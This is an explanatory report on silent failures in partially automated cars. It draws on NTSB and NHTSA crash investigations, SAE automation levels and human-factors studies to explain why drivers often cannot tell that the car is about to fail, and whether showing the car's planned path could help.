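# Silent failures in automated vehicles: why drivers do not see the crash coming, and whether showing the car's planned path helps

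## What is a silent failure, and who is meant to catch it?

A silent failure is an error in a car's driving automation that leads towards an unsafe manoeuvre without warning the driver. Researchers use the term when studying cars that steer and control their own speed with a person at the wheel. In most of these cars, that person is supposed to step in when the automation goes wrong, and without a warning they have to notice the error themselves.

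A car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway with its assisted driving switched on, following a van. The van changes lanes, revealing a broken-down lorry stopped 150 metres ahead in the car's lane. The car's software has not detected the lorry. No chime sounds, no symbol on the dashboard changes, and the car holds its speed as it would on an empty road.

Engineers measure the urgency of such a moment by time to collision, the seconds left before impact if speed and course stay the same. For a stationary obstacle, it is the gap divided by the car's speed, so 150 metres at 27.8 metres per second gives 5.4 seconds. The driver has less time than that to react, because stopping the car with hard braking on a dry road, at roughly 7 metres per second squared, takes about 55 metres, which the car would otherwise cover in 2 seconds. That leaves about 3.4 seconds to see the lorry, realise that the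 car is not going to slow down, and press the brake.

### Perception, planning and control

The software in such a car does three jobs many times a second. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of what is around the car, such as lane lines, vehicles and people, with the position and usually the speed of each. Planning uses that list to work out a planned path, which is the positions and speeds the car should follow over the next few seconds. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Some newer systems use a single neural network trained to go from camera images to a path, and in those systems the three jobs describe the work done rather than separate programs.

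An error can occur at any of these stages. In perception, the software may miss the lorry, mistake it for an overhead sign or place it in the wrong lane. In planning, the software may detect the lorry correctly but wrongly predict that it will pull away, or choose too small a gap. In control, the car may fail to follow a sound path, perhaps because the steering motor delivers less force than the software commanded.

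Each step works on the output of the one before, so an early error affects the later steps. If the lorry is missing from the list, the planning software can work correctly and still produce a path straight through the lorry. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a driving-simulator study of how displays might help, defines silent failures as those in which perception has missed the hazard, or the planned path conflicts with it, or both, and the driver gets no request to take over. The definition excludes pure control errors.

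The steps are hard to tell apart from the driver's seat. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) simulated failures by adding a constant bias to a car's steering on a bend, so that it drifted towards the edge of the road. This looks like a control fault, but the real-world cause they suggest is a perception fault, in which the car loses one boundary of its lane and starts following some other marking. For such drifts they use time to lane crossing, a measure related to time to collision. The time left when the driver takes over is the time to lane crossing at the start of the failure minus the driver's reaction time. In one of their failures the car would have left the road after 4.7 seconds, so a driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have had 2.7 seconds left.

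### Why no takeover request comes

In a takeover, the driver resumes control by steering, braking or accelerating. A takeover request is a signal from the car for the driver to take over. Cars can issue these requests when the software detects that it has reached a limit, for example because lane lines have faded or low sun has blinded a camera. Mole and colleagues contrast this planned transfer of control with cases in which the car's ability to drive safely and its ability to monitor its own performance are impaired together. They say this can happen when the system malfunctions, reaches a limit it cannot recognise, or misclassifies or fails to classify something on the road.

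The lorry example shows why the two abilities tend to fail together. The software makes a request only when some internal quantity crosses a threshold. Low confidence in a detection could trigger one, but here the software has not detected the lorry. A conflict between the planned path and an obstacle could also trigger one, but the software checks the path against its list of obstacles, which has nothing in that lane. Every check that uses this faulty list finds no problem.

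A car can sometimes warn the driver even when one of its sensors misses a hazard. If the camera misses a lorry but a second sensor, such as a radar, detects it, and the software processes the two sensors' data separately, the disagreement can trigger a warning. Automatic emergency braking may also cut in. The car is unable to warn the driver only when the error has reached everything the warning depends on. How often that happens varies with the car's design, and a driver has little chance of knowing how often.

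### Whose job it is at Level 2 and at Level 3

The usual reference for dividing the work between car and driver is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), from the engineering standards body SAE International. Most people in the field call it J3016. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, two of which matter here.

Level 2, or partial automation, supports the driver with both steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary and driver intervention when needed". SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) classes Tesla's Autopilot as a Level 2 driver support feature. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself within set conditions, and a person has to take over only after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". SAE cautions that these short wordings, new in the September 2026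 edition, are not the formal definitions. They agree, though, with the older plain-language chart reprinted in the magazine SAE Update (2022), where the Level 3 entry reads "When the feature requests, you must drive".

At Level 2, the driver is responsible for catching the undetected lorry. The driver has to supervise the whole time and step in when needed, whether or not the car gives a signal. SAE defines a person's role by the design of the system, whatever that person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. J3016 does not cover how well people perform this duty.

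At Level 3 the driver need not watch the road and may be reading, but must respond to an alert or an evident malfunction of the vehicle. A silent failure brings no alert. It also does not clearly count as a vehicle malfunction, because SAE's model treats the driving automation as separate from the rest of the vehicle. A burst tyre would count as an evident malfunction, but a lorry missing from the software's list of objects is neither evident nor a vehicle fault in that sense. No person has the task of catching it. From Level 3 upwards, SAE makes crash avoidance part of the automation's job, so the system that missed the lorry is also responsible for not hitting it.

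The levels apply to the feature in use, and one car can have features at different levels. A driver may be free to look away in slow motorway traffic but become the only safeguard again when the traffic speeds up and a different feature takes over.

Researchers do not always keep to this scheme. The systematic review *Human Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles* correctly states that Level 3 does not require supervision, but then describes the driver's new role as a supervisor who can do other things. Some experimenters write that Level 3 demands active supervision, which is SAE's requirement for Level 2. Wang and colleagues study Level 2 but call the software an "automated driving system", a term SAE reserves for Level 3 and above. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) blame such loose usage on how quickly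 studies have accumulated and on gaps in the standards. If experimenters tell participants to watch the road throughout, the results apply to Level 2, whatever level the title gives, and we can learn little from them about a driver who has been answering email for ten minutes.

Supervising an automated car requires situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines this as perceiving what is around, understanding it and projecting what will happen next, a definition Wang and colleagues adopt. A driver can see the lorry and understand that it is stationary but still get the projection wrong, because what happens next depends partly on what the car is about to do. Designers can try to supply that information through the human-machine interface (HMI), the displays, sounds and controls that pass information between car and driver. One option is a head-up display, which projects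 an image into the driver's forward view. Wang and colleagues simulated an augmented-reality version, in which graphics such as the car's planned path appear attached to the road scene.

### What does not count as silent

Most research on handing control back to drivers concerns announced failures, in which the car first asks the driver to take over. The driver then has to respond quickly and well to a known signal. In a silent failure, the driver must first notice, without a request, that a response is needed.

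Wang and colleagues count a failure as silent even if a warning comes "very late", while Mole and colleagues use the term only when there is no explicit alert. The rest of this report uses the stricter definition because it is clearer. Mole and colleagues also point out that a failure is in effect silent when the only alert is a visual icon outside the driver's field of view. A driver looking at the mirror, for example, would not see a small symbol behind the steering wheel.

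Needless braking, in which the car slows sharply for an obstacle that does not exist, can also come without any alert, and it can cause a crash when the driver behind has no time to react. But the driver of the braking car feels the change in motion at once, whereas the car heading for the lorry is behaving exactly as it did a minute earlier, when all was well.

Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, a thesis from the University of Toronto, separates predictable failures, which have cues in the surroundings, from unpredictable ones, which have none. Silent failures can be of either kind, because predictability depends on the road rather than on the car's signals. For example, a car may give no warning when it loses its lane where roadworks have removed the markings, but an experienced driver could have seen the trouble coming. In the lorry example, the cue is the lorry itself,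 which helps only a driver who already suspects that the car may not brake for it.

In Mole and colleagues' list, one route to a silent failure is a limitation that the system cannot recognise. This fits poorly with classifications in which known limitations produce warnings and malfunctions produce silence. SAE defines a system failure as a malfunction, so by its definition a car has not failed if it does not detect a stationary lorry because its software was never good at recognising them. The driver is in the same position either way, so "failure" here covers both.

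### How researchers classify the failures

In *Where Failures May Occur in Automated Driving*, Chen and colleagues (2023) used fault trees to study transfers of control at Levels 2 and 3. To draw a fault tree, an engineer starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it, joining them with "and" where all are necessary and "or" where any one is enough. Chen and colleagues traced failures both to the conditions the system was designed for and to the interaction between human and machine.

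In a small fault tree for the lorry example, the car hits the lorry if neither the automation nor the driver brakes in time. The automation can fail through an error in perception, planning or control. The driver can fail by not looking, by looking but expecting the car to brake, or by braking too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automation misses one stopped vehicle in 10,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. If these failures were independent, they would coincide once in a million encounters. They are not independent, because the missed detection that keeps the car from braking also keeps it from warning the driver, who has by then seen it brake by itself many times. The calculation should therefore use the driver's chance of failing given that the automation has already failed without a sign, which is likely to be a good deal higher than one in 100.

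*How Are Automation Failures Characterized in the Driving Domain?* (Kanaan and Donmez, 2024), a scoping review of 164 studies, sorts the failures in them into three main groups, using a scheme that began with airliner accidents. Elementary failures are the loss of a single function, through a failed sensor or a programming fault. Systemic failures arise when parts interact badly, or when the automation keeps running outside the conditions it was designed for. Human-automation interaction breakdowns are mismatches between the design and the person using it, such as an operating mode the user cannot see.

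Of the cases Kanaan and Donmez could classify, 88 per cent were interaction breakdowns in which the automation enters an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used a systemic failure. These numbers need some care because the boundaries between the groups are not sharp. The undetected lorry could count as a systemic failure, since the automation is pursuing its ordinary goals based on a faulty picture, or as an interaction breakdown, since the driver cannot see that picture. The review's main finding does not depend on how such cases are classified. They conclude that many of the studies staged much the same takeover scenario, and that these scenarios may not capture the variety of failures that happen on real roads.

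## What do silent failures look like in real crashes?

The most detailed accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators recover the data a car stored before impact, so they can compare what the software detected with what the driver was doing, sometimes to a tenth of a second. Three of its final reports cover crashes in which the automation drove towards something an attentive person would have avoided.

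### Williston, Florida, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 119 km/h on a divided highway near Williston. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was steering and holding its speed. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the car's side of the road. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

The timings come from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The driver last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, when he raised the set speed. For the final 1 minute 35 seconds, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead. The road had a crest west of the junction, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The car was going downhill when the motor's output began to fall 9.7 seconds before impact,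 so the drop was not necessarily a reaction to the lorry. Neither the driver nor the software braked, and the steering hardly moved.

The data contain no sign that the software detected the lorry as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object. They do not include the car's planned path, but its steady speed and steering are consistent with a plan to continue as if the lane were empty.

Autopilot warned the driver during the trip, but not about the lorry. It detected hands on the wheel by sensing the small turning forces they applied, and in 37 minutes of use it detected them for only 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages telling the driver to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. These alerts depended mainly on how long the driver's hands had been off the wheel, and at that speed the first could take between one and five minutes to appear. After the crash, Tesla cut the wait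 to two minutes on a clear road and three behind another car, still far longer than the 10 seconds for which the lorry could have been visible.

We do not know what the driver was doing. The NTSB found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, but his phone and one laptop were too damaged to examine conclusively. Stopping from 119 km/h at 7 metres per second squared takes about 78 metres, a distance the car would cover in 2.4 seconds at full speed. The lorry had not started its turn when the car first came into view, so the car's driver had less than the full 10.4 seconds to see the danger. The NTSB still concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

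The car also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both switched on. Tesla had designed them for vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera could not classify an object as a vehicle, the emergency braking worked only if both the camera and the radar detected the object. Requiring both sensors reduces needless braking, but the system will not brake if either sensor misses the object.

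The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), surveyed a dozen other manufacturers, and none had designed the emergency braking in its models up to 2016 to respond to crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, so in engineering terms nothing had malfunctioned.

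The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the lorry driver failed to yield and the car driver was inattentive from relying too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed him to stop paying attention to driving for long periods. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to roads with entry and exit ramps, but the car let him use it on this highway, which had ordinary junctions.

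### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her several seconds earlier. Uber was developing the software to do all the driving, but a safety operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and intervene. In practice, she had the same duty as a Level 2 driver.

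The NTSB found that the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 72 km/h. It classified her as a vehicle, then at various times as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, the software stopped using an object's earlier movements whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept losing the best evidence that she was crossing the road, and at times predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane.

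At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, that plan no longer worked, and the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to avoid braking hard for false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

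The car had already slowed a little, but only because it planned to turn right at the junction ahead. Even someone watching the speedometer could have mistaken this for a response to the pedestrian.

Uber designed its system not to use emergency braking when it could only soften a crash, not prevent it. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the pedestrian at less than 30 km/h if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the system determined that a collision was imminent. This assumes that the brakes reached full force at once, which real brakes do not. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber had deactivated them.

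The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it, so she missed nearly all of the period when the system was tracking the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator who used to ride in the test cars.

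The Tempe crash does not quite meet the strict definition of a silent failure, because the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. That was too late to help, because nobody can hear a sound, look up, understand the scene and brake in a fifth of a second. The software had detected the woman 5.4 seconds before the alert but gave the operator no sign until then that anything was wrong.

### Mountain View, California, 2018

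Five days later, on the morning of 23 March, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot on US Highway 101 in Mountain View was approaching a point where an exit lane splits off to the left. A paved triangle separates the diverging lanes, with a concrete barrier at the far end. A crash attenuator, a crushable cushion, should have protected the end of the barrier, but an earlier crash had flattened it.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes a Tesla that steered itself out of its lane. About six seconds before impact, the car was following another vehicle when Autopilot steered it left into the triangular area between the highway and an exit ramp. About two seconds later, it was no longer following that vehicle. It detected nothing ahead, so it sped up from about 100 km/h to 114 km/h towards the driver's set speed of 121 km/h (75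 mph), and hit a crash attenuator, the barrier meant to absorb impacts. The driver died.

Here the software misjudged where the lane was. The NTSB attributed the steering to limits in how Autopilot processed its camera images. Mole and colleagues had this sort of error in mind when they simulated a car that drifts after it starts following the wrong marking. The acceleration was correct given where the software placed the lane, because a car with a clear lane ahead should return to its set speed.

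The car did not alert the driver that it was leaving its lane. Tesla had not designed the collision warning and emergency braking to detect an attenuator, and neither activated. The last reminder to hold the wheel had come more than 15 minutes earlier. Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel in the final six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that a game on the driver's phone had distracted him.

The driver had told his wife that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, so he had reason to expect the failure there. But the car gave him no signal that it was happening again.

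At Mountain View, anyone watching the road could have seen the error in the car's movement for about six seconds. At Williston, the car's movement would have been correct on an empty highway, and at Tempe, the car was slowing for its turn. In those two cases, a person watching the road could see the hazard but could not tell from the car's movement whether the software had allowed for it.

### The 2026 investigation into poor visibility

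The largest current US investigation of this problem concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This is Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded this to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

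NHTSA's investigation of FSD now covers the system's alleged failure to warn drivers as well as how it drives in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) alleged that the system failed to react properly to poor visibility. The 2026 document of the same title, which opened the engineering analysis, alleges that the system fails to detect its own degraded state and to warn the driver.

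Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. It then added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. If that software fails to detect fog, for example, the driver gets no alert, even when the cameras have also missed the car ahead.

NHTSA's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

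Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When NHTSA closed the earlier evaluation, it also noted Tesla's public statement that a new way of reading the camera sensors removes the problem of glare. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released that update or which cars had it.

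In a letter dated 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA told Tesla that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to intervene. The regulator asked which poor-visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise, and how long it takes to alert the driver after recognising one. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A driver looking at the road is less likely to notice a silent yellow message than a red one with a sound.

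Two of NHTSA's requests bear directly on whether a display could help. For each crash, the agency wants a recreation of what the car's screen would have shown just before and during the impact, and a rendering of the system's planned path that includes the relevant road users. If Tesla can supply both, investigators could compare what the screen showed the driver with what the software planned to do. The NTSB could not do this for Williston, where the camera images it recovered did not show the crash.

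In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking. Raising the threshold for reacting to a doubtful object reduces needless stops but increases missed hazards, and the same trade-off applies to a warning about fog. NHTSA has not established that Tesla's thresholds caused any of the crashes, and it still calls the defect alleged.

### Fairfield, California, October 2026

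Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield and hit a parked patrol car. The California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes with cones and flares while its officers dealt with an earlier fatal crash. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, the Tesla entered the closure at freeway speed. The crash seriously injured two officers inside the patrol car. Two others standing behind it ran clear, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

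Dashcam video shows the collision. The 22-year-old driver told officers he had been asleep with FSD switched on, and investigators said he was not drunk. His statement is the main evidence that FSD was driving. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, investigators had not independently confirmed his statement, and the Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version.

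If FSD was on, the car's logs may show whether the car detected the cones and the patrol car, and whether it tried to wake or alert the driver. If it sounded an alarm and he slept through it, this was not a silent failure. If the driver-monitoring system failed to notice that he was asleep, that would be a separate fault. No evidence so far links the crash to the poor-visibility problem in EA26002.

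### What the US crash reports can show

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The rule is deliberately broad, so that crashes are still reported when the software disengages at the last moment. But a car at 120 km/h covers a kilometre in 30 seconds, and the driver may have switched the system off or overridden it well before reaching the crash site. The reports therefore also include crashes that the automation did not cause.

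The clearest example is a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, in which a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on, and local authorities first reported that the car's automation was engaged. The NTSB published its preliminary findings in July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, but the car's data showed that he then overrode it.

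In a fatal crash in Texas, a Tesla driver pressed the accelerator all the way down and hit a house. The car was doing more than 113 km/h on a street with a 48 km/h limit, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. The driver said he had passed out, and why he accelerated remains unclear. A table that recorded only whether FSD was active within 30 seconds of a crash could list this one beside a crash in which FSD drove into a lorry without alerting the driver.

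Other reports omit the details needed to tell the two apart. On 31 May 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned lorry on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, killing three people. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*, which summarises an article in the trade publication Electrek, gives the system's status in Tesla's report as "Verified Engaged". This means Tesla had confirmed from the car's data that Autopilot or FSD was active. The crash looks a lot like a silent failure, but Tesla withheld the description of events and the software version as confidential business information. The public cannot tell whether the car detected the lorry, whether it warned the driver or whether he tried to take over.

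UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* describes a crash on 30 September in which a Model X left the road in Naples and hit a traffic-light pole. The status was again "Verified Engaged", and Tesla again withheld the description.

The monthly totals also may not show how many crashes happened or when. UA.News cites Electrek's count of 264 Tesla reports for September 2026, the highest monthly figure in the data. But the September filings included the Interstate 75 crash, which happened in May, so a high number of reports does not necessarily mean that more crashes happened that month. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

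NHTSA also sends its own teams to selected crashes, including the Katy crash. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports 46 of these special investigations involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology over the past decade, with at least one death in more than a dozen of them. These investigations can provide far more detail about each crash than a manufacturer's form. But because NHTSA picks the cases, they are not a random sample of crashes, let alone of failures.

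Even a complete and accurate list of crashes would not show how often silent failures happen, because drivers catch some of them, for example by braking in time for a lorry the car has not detected, and then there is no crash to report. Suppose investigators found nine crashes and proved that a silent failure caused each one. There were 18 failures if drivers catch half of them, but 9,000 if drivers catch 999 in every 1,000. Investigators cannot work out from the crash reports what share drivers catch.

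Calculating a rate also requires a measure of use, such as the distance driven with the system on, ideally broken down by road type and weather. The NTSB called the lack of such data a safety issue in its Williston report. Nine years later, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode.

The same filter affects what the crashes suggest about drivers. The operator at Tempe and the driver at Mountain View were both occupied with their phones, and the driver at Fairfield said he was asleep. Inattentive people miss more failures, so they will be over-represented among those who crash. These cases are good evidence that a distracted driver is a poor safeguard, but we can learn little from them about how often a driver watching the road would miss the same failure.

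## Why can an attentive driver not tell that the car is about to fail?

A driver watching the road can see a stopped lorry ahead but cannot see whether the car's software has detected it. A working car and a failing one hold the same speed in the same lane until the working car would start to brake. Before then, even a driver watching closely cannot tell them apart unless a display shows what the software has detected or plans to do.

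### Two cars that behave alike

In the lorry example, the car is travelling at 100 km/h when the lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead. Suppose this car, when it works, starts braking for a stopped vehicle at a time to collision of 4 seconds, which at this speed is 111 metres away. Even the working car would not brake for the first 1.4 seconds after the lorry appears.

At 4 seconds, the working car starts to brake and the failing car does not. The working car has to brake at about 3.5 metres per second squared to stop in the space it has, and its driver would feel that clearly. The driver of the failing car feels no change. Watching the road helps little at this stage, because a second later the failing car is less than 2 metres closer to the lorry than the working car would have been, with more than 80 metres still to go. The driver has to notice that the car has not braked, and can only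 guess when it should have started.

Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, slightly harder than the opening example assumed, stops the car in 48 metres. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 1.7 seconds, so the driver must start braking at least 1.7 seconds before the car would reach the lorry. That leaves about 2.3 seconds to notice that the car has not slowed, decide that it will not, and press the pedal. A driver who brakes half a second too late hits the lorry at about 54 km/h. Whether 2.3 seconds is enough depends on how fast people react when nothing prompts them.

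In general, the driver has T − v/2a seconds to start braking, where T is the time to collision at which a working car starts braking, v is the speed and a is the hardest braking the road allows. If the car normally waits until 3 seconds before impact to brake, the driver has only 1.3 seconds. A car that brakes late is therefore harder to supervise than one that brakes early, even if both always stop in time. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, the original 2.3 seconds shrinks to 1.2. Steering around the lorry may take less time than stopping, but only if the next lane is free.

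The driver also does not know T exactly, because cars do not always brake at the same point. Suppose the software misses one vehicle in 10,000, the invented figure used earlier, and in one encounter in 100 detects the vehicle but brakes half a second later than usual. A million encounters would then include 100 misses and about 10,000 cases of late braking. A driver who has waited half a second past the usual point without feeling the car brake would be right 99 times in 100 to think that it is just late.

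The driver should still brake, because a needless stop usually does little harm and a collision with a lorry can kill. But the driver would be acting on a suspicion that is nearly always wrong, and better software makes it wrong more often. If the software misses only one vehicle in 100,000, then 999 of every 1,000 suspected misses are just the car braking late.

Drivers could avoid the problem by braking for every stopped vehicle before the 4-second point, since they would then not need to tell a car that will stop from one that won't. But they would give up the car's help at every queue of traffic and never find out whether the car would have stopped. Few people seem likely to drive this way for long.

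### Expecting the car to act

Most drivers instead have to rely on what they expect the car to do. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested how far such expectations can mislead people who are watching the road. The researchers, all from Volvo Cars, asked 106 of the company's employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, to supervise a self-steering car on a Swedish test track.

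The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. This left the driver about 3 seconds from a collision.

In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only a short instruction to supervise, and the car braked by itself. The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, and the researchers gave them much more help. Reminders appeared when these drivers looked away for too long. Sixteen of the 76 read a manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility. The other 60 were trained for half an hour, most of them in a classroom, and were told that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

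Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Among the trained drivers, 9 of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, as did 7 of the 30 who did not have to. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but stopped because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag".

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021) studied videos of the same 76 drives. They cite an earlier analysis in which 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. They class the failure to detect the bag as a declared limitation of the system, which counts as a silent failure in this report.

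Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. They gave these ratings after the event, so some ratings may reflect drivers' attempts to explain the crash to themselves. The videos are firmer evidence on timing, and they show that high-trust drivers generally reacted later than the others or not at all. But Pipkorn and colleagues used the same after-the-event ratings to decide who counted as high-trust.

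The 28 per cent is not a crash rate for real roads, because the drivers knew they were in a study with a safety driver in the back, and some who crashed said that hitting the target probably would not have been dangerous. They also had little time. By Pipkorn and colleagues' timings, the obstacle was fully in view only 2.5 seconds before impact. Hard braking from 70 km/h takes 1.2 seconds, leaving 1.3 to decide. But there was no traffic to stop them steering around the obstacle, and 72 per cent of the drivers avoided it.

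Drivers' expectations can also lead them to accept an error they can see. Halfway through the second experiment, the car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. A driver who trusts the car can mistake such a drift for a deliberate lane change. The drift also did not put every driver on guard, and five of the 16 hit the bag a quarter of an hour later.

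### Watching for something that rarely happens

Even people who are trying to pay attention get worse over time at spotting rare, unpredictable events. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked 22 people to monitor a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and spot vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. During the drive, their detection rate fell by more than 30 per cent, and they took longer to respond to the hazards they did detect. They also found the task demanding and stressful, which does not suggest that they had stopped trying.

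The task is very different from supervising a car on a motorway. A follow-up by the same three researchers used nearly the same procedure. A stopped car emerged from fog every 2 or 4 seconds and stayed in view for a third of a second. Participants had to press a button if its nose stuck out 38 centimetres into their lane, which happened with about one in 20 cars. A real driver makes far fewer such judgements and usually has longer for each.

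Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the vigilance decrement and the tasks used in published experiments on driving vigilance. They also found major differences between simulator and on-road studies. The 30 per cent figure should therefore not be applied to ordinary driving.

There is evidence of some decline in alertness on real roads too. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan with Level 2 systems while responding to a detection task. Performance declined more over time with the automation on than in manual driving. The task measured general alertness, not whether drivers would have caught a mistake by the car.

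Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that constant checking uses up mental resources faster than the driver can recover them (overload). Another is that the driver has so little to do that their mind wanders (underload). In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) favour the underload theory for monotonous motorway driving with partial automation.

Greenlee's team designed the follow-up to test these theories. They made monitoring harder for some of the 60 participants by showing stopped cars more often, or by making it unpredictable which side of the road the next one would appear on. Detection was worse in the harder conditions, which fits overload better than boredom, because a busier task should have reduced boredom. But performance did not decline significantly faster in those conditions, so the experiment shows more clearly that harder monitoring worsens detection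 than that overload causes the decline.

It also cannot rule out underload on an empty motorway, where a driver may see nothing worth checking for half an hour. The distinction matters because an overloaded driver needs breaks or less to monitor, while an underloaded one needs more to do. A display that requires constant checking could therefore help an underloaded driver but tire an overloaded one.

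Long drives wear people down even without automation. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, describe a 2024 experiment by Greenlee's team that compared manual and Level 2 driving over 40 minutes. Drivers detected hazards about equally well overall, but their performance fell more steeply at Level 2, where they also became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

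### Relying more on a car that keeps working

Drivers also learn from trips where nothing goes wrong. Victor and colleagues link their results to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The better the automation works, the less attention people give it, and the less able they are to take over when it fails.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a driver trusts the car and how well it performs in the current situation. A driver who trusts a good system on a clear motorway is right to do so, and that trust is well calibrated. If the car's performance then gets worse and the driver has no sign of it, the driver will trust the car too much.

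Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tracked trust during simulated motorway drives of about 15 minutes. Their 40 participants used a Level 3 system and could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. They asked participants eight times per drive to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 7, and recorded where they looked.

Participants became more careful when they could see a reason to. In sunny weather with a reliable car, their average trust was 5.7. In a second drive, the researchers added heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves and a threat to cut participants' payment for poor driving, and average trust fell to 3.8. Participants took control 3.3 times on average, up from 1.3, and spent 27 per cent of the time looking at the video, down from 42 per cent.

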